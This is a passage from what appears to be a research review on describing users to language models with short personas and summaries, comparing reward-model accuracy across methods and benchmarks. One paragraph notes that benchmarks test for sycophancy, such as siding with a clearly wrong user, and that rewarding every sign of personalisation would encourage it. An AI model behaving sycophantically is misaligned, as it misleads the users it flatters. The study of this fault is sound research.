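|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 54.2% | 53.7% | 56.7% | 51.7% | 52.8% | 54.4% |
| Persona only | 50.9% | 57.4% | 53.7% | 51.1% | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Examples only | 53.2% | 55.1% | 62.0% | 51.7% | 54.9% | 57.8% |
| Both | 52.5% | 57.9% | 62.0% | 51.5% | 53.3% | 57.0% |

(3B, 8B and 70B are the number of parameters in billions. The 95% confidence intervals are about 4 points either way on Chatbot Arena and 1.2 on PRISM.)

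With the largest model, the examples helped on both datasets and the persona did not. Adding the persona to the examples made no difference on Chatbot Arena and may have hurt slightly on PRISM. These results fit Ryan and colleagues' conclusion that examples convey subtleties that personas miss. With the smallest model, neither the examples nor the persona helped, and plain demographics did better on PRISM, at 55.0%.

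The instructions for writing the persona also affected accuracy. When the 8B model used instructions developed with the 70B model, its accuracy with a persona alone rose to 59.2% on Chatbot Arena and 55.0% on PRISM. So when one persona gives poor results, a different persona of the same length might do better.

Ryan and colleagues also checked the personas against what PRISM participants had said they wanted from an AI. A language model judged 56.1% of the 70B model's personas a strong match for their own user's statement, but also 46% to 47% a strong match for a randomly chosen user's. Many of the personas must have been general enough to suit almost anyone. This could explain why they helped so little, although people's statements are an imperfect guide to their choices.

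Personas had even less effect on reward models that Ryan and colleagues trained on other users' choices. Adding a persona changed accuracy by between −1.2 and +0.7 points across the six combinations of model size and dataset, well within the margins of error. These models had already learned what users of each site generally prefer, and the personas seem to have added little to that.

### The same profile can help one model and harm another

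Ma and colleagues compared five kinds of reward model in three subject areas, with and without a written profile of the user. The profile improved accuracy in 12 of the 15 comparisons when the base was an 8B model, but in only five of 15 when it was a 3B model. The profile had the largest effect on PAL, a method that treats each user as a mixture of a few typical users. Averaged over the three subjects, the profile raised PAL's accuracy by 5.5 points with the 8B model and lowered it by 5.9 points with the 3B model.

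The gains with the larger model are less impressive than the count suggests. An ordinary reward model built on the 8B model scored 61.1% with the profile, while one built on the 3B model scored 70.4% without it. The profile may partly have made up for weaknesses in the larger model unrelated to personalisation. For two of the five methods, the version "without" a profile still received some information about the user, so the comparison measures only what the profile added to that information.

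Standard reward models became less accurate when the researchers pasted a user's past questions directly into the prompt. Their accuracy recovered, and often exceeded its original level, when a separate model first used the history to infer what the user would want from an answer to the current question. *P-GenRM* writes criteria for each request in a similar way. When Ma and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash the true criteria, typically about five per question, it was 97.8% to 99.1% accurate.

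That near-perfect score was almost guaranteed, because the criteria had determined how the two responses were written. It does show that a very short text can be enough to judge responses to one request, if it is the right text for that request. But a fixed description also has to work for future requests.

### Training the summary together with the reward model

Language models with no special training for the task write the personas in SynthesizeMe and the value profiles. In PLUS, Nam and colleagues train the model that writes the summaries along with the reward model. The reward model learns from the latest summaries, and its predictions determine the summary model's reward, so the two adapt to each other.

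The PLUS experiments used two sets of artificial users like those in the VPL tests, one with two types of user and one with four.

| What the reward model received | Two types of user | Four types of user |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 58.1% | 53.5% |
| The user's full history | 59.6% | 57.2% |
| A summary from an untrained writer | 59.9% | 56.9% |
| A summary from a trained writer | 69.4% | 62.1% |
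| A sentence stating the user's true priorities | 69.1% | 70.6% |

Using a stronger model to write the summaries did not make up for a lack of training on the task. Summaries from GPT-4o, paired with a larger reward model, gave 59.3% and 60.8%. The main problem seems to be knowing what to include. In a simpler test with cat lovers and dog lovers, an untrained summariser wrote in one case that the user liked short, factual answers, while the trained one correctly identified an interest in cats.

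The test strongly favours short descriptions, because each artificial user has the same priorities in every conversation and one sentence can state them completely. Even with priorities this simple, the trained summaries in the four-type case were 8.5 points less accurate than the true sentence, which is a reason for caution about using them for people with more complicated priorities.

The advantage was smaller with real users. PLUS scored 62.9% on new conversations by PRISM participants in the training data, compared with 60.1% for the full history and 59.8% for a shared model. Nam and colleagues note that this test assumes that a person's preferences stay the same across topics. All the personalised models did poorly for participants not in the training data.

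The PLUS and SynthesizeMe results appear to conflict, since summaries beat past choices in PLUS and past choices beat personas in SynthesizeMe. A summary written from a record cannot contain more information about the person than the record does, so a model that predicts better from the summary must have failed to use something in the record. PLUS used reward models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, which may get little from a long history. In SynthesizeMe, past choices worked best when a 70-billion-parameter model read them, and the method had already selected the most helpful ones. Developers who use a small model may therefore need a good summary even if they have the full record.

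### Facts that a model has but does not use

Models also fail to act on facts stated in a persona. In *AgentPersonaBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 20 recent models detailed personas with hundreds of attributes, then set them everyday tasks in which one or more of those attributes should determine the model's actions. For instance, a model playing a vegan has to order a meal, and passes if the meal contains no animal products. The trait is stated in the persona though not in the task, so missing information cannot explain a failure.

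Scores were lower when several traits mattered at once. It is tempting to conclude that models have particular trouble combining traits, but passing several checks is harder than passing one even if the traits do not affect one another. If a model acts on each trait 74.4% of the time, and failures are independent, it will act on all three in a task 0.744³ = 41% of the time. The last column of the table gives this figure for each model:

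| | One trait | Several traits | Three independent traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.7% | 82.8% | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.6% | 80.6% | 58% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.4% | 45.7% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 64.8% | 36.4% | 27% |

All four models did better than independence would predict. The comparison is rough because the single-trait and multi-trait tasks are different, but it shows no sign that combining traits adds difficulty of its own. Huang and colleagues make the same point, and say that testing for such added difficulty would require matched versions of the same task. The traits also do not interact the way Nora's deadline and draft do. If a person is vegan and writes code without comments, both traits apply, and neither changes what the other requires.

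The setting affected the results even when the persona and the task stayed the same. Huang and colleagues ran 140 single-trait scenarios as a survey, a chat, a website and a desktop application. GPT-6 Astra passed 80% to 89% of the scenarios in any single setting, but only 64.3% in all four. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 37.9% in all four. Some of these failures may come from difficulty operating a website or an application rather than from failing to follow the persona.

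*AgentPersonaBench* rewards a model for applying a trait whenever a task calls for it. A personal assistant must also recognise when a preference does not apply. Yoon and colleagues conclude that models apply stored preferences more or less often overall, instead of choosing the right ones for each situation. Asking models to be selective, or to reason first, changed how often they applied preferences but did not solve this problem. Making a model follow its persona more strictly might therefore raise its score on *AgentPersonaBench* and lower it on Yoon and colleagues' benchmark.

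Several benchmarks test for irrelevant personalisation. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) adds user profiles to arithmetic and general-knowledge questions, whose answers do not depend on who is asking, and checks for needless personal references and lost accuracy. *OP-Bench* (2026) includes questions on subjects unrelated to the user's stored preferences. Both also test for sycophancy, such as siding with a user who is clearly in the wrong. A reward model that gave credit for every sign of personalisation would encourage these faults in any chatbot trained on its scores.

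*Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) labels each stored preference "apply" or "suppress" for the current request, so the researchers can check a model's decision about the preference separately from the answer it writes. In Lu and colleagues' tests, the decision and the answer often disagreed.

### Noticing that a fact is missing

A model could ask for an important fact that a description lacks, but it would first have to identify what is missing. *Is He Extroverted?* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 300 questions from the television comedies *Friends*, *Frasier* and *The Office*, such as whether one character would marry another. The model received the scene, the age and gender of the character answering, and that character's relationship to the person asking, and had to list the missing facts that would most affect the answer. Human annotators had identified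 an average of 3.5 such facts per question.

The best model found 58% of the annotators' facts, and 41% of the facts it listed matched theirs. These figures partly reflect how subjective the task is, because only 59% of each annotator's list overlapped with the others'. The models tested, including GPT-4.1, were also older.

The lists differed more clearly in the kinds of fact they contained. A quarter of the facts people listed were about relationships, compared with 5% of those GPT-4.1 listed. What a character would do for someone often depends on how close the two are, which varies with who is asking. A persona that describes only the character's lasting traits would leave this out.

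Su and colleagues did not test whether supplying the missing facts improves predictions, but their approach is a promising alternative to lengthening every persona. In Nora's case, a chatbot that could recognise that the deadline mattered would need to ask only one question, instead of needing a description that anticipated every circumstance.

### Why use a short text at all

A user can read and correct a short text much more easily than a vector of 512 numbers or a long record of past votes. If Nora reads that she "likes blunt feedback", she can add "unless the work is due today". Nam and colleagues suggest showing users their summaries and letting them edit or remove information, but they did not test whether users would do this or whether their changes would improve predictions.

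Different models can also use the same text description, whereas a learned vector normally works only with the model that produced it. Nam and colleagues gave summaries from PLUS to GPT-4o without further training. A reward model that had the users' own survey statements rated GPT-4o's personalised answers above its ordinary ones 72% of the time for new PRISM users, but the users themselves did not judge the answers. Ryan and colleagues found that prompts written by one model usually worked well with another, and that even a 3B model's prompts helped GPT-4o-mini. Those prompts included past choices as well as personas, so the result does not show that personas alone would work across models.

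A readable description can still be inaccurate, and a plausible but generic persona may be harder to correct than an obviously wrong one. Nora would probably agree that she values clear, well-organised answers. Most people would, so her agreement would give the model no information about her that it could not have assumed.

### What a description has to be adequate for

To judge whether a short description is good enough for predicting a person's choices, a natural test is to add the fuller record and see whether the predictions improve. If they don't, the description is adequate for that model and those requests. A more capable model might find something useful in the record, and other requests might depend on details that the description leaves out.

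A description needs less detail if it is only used to rank two responses, because it can omit anything that wouldn't change which one the person prefers. A developer should check the rankings separately for each kind of situation, because average accuracy can be high even when the rankings are wrong in one of them, such as on deadline days.

A simulated population's answers must also vary as much as real people's do. In Park and colleagues' study, the spread of the simulated answers was 70% of the real spread when the simulations were based on demographics, and 87% when they were based on interviews and surveys. Someone using the richer records to estimate how divided the public is would still get too low a figure, even though those records predicted individuals fairly well.

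An assistant that acts for someone needs to avoid rare but serious mistakes. A persona that leads to the right meal in 19 orders out of 20 may be good enough for someone who prefers vegetarian food, but not for someone with a severe allergy. The persona should include the allergy even if including it hardly affects the model's average accuracy.

A text that users can understand and correct may be the better choice for giving them control, even if it predicts slightly worse. A chatbot could keep such a text for Nora to read, along with a record of her past choices and their circumstances, and consult the relevant past choices when she makes a request.
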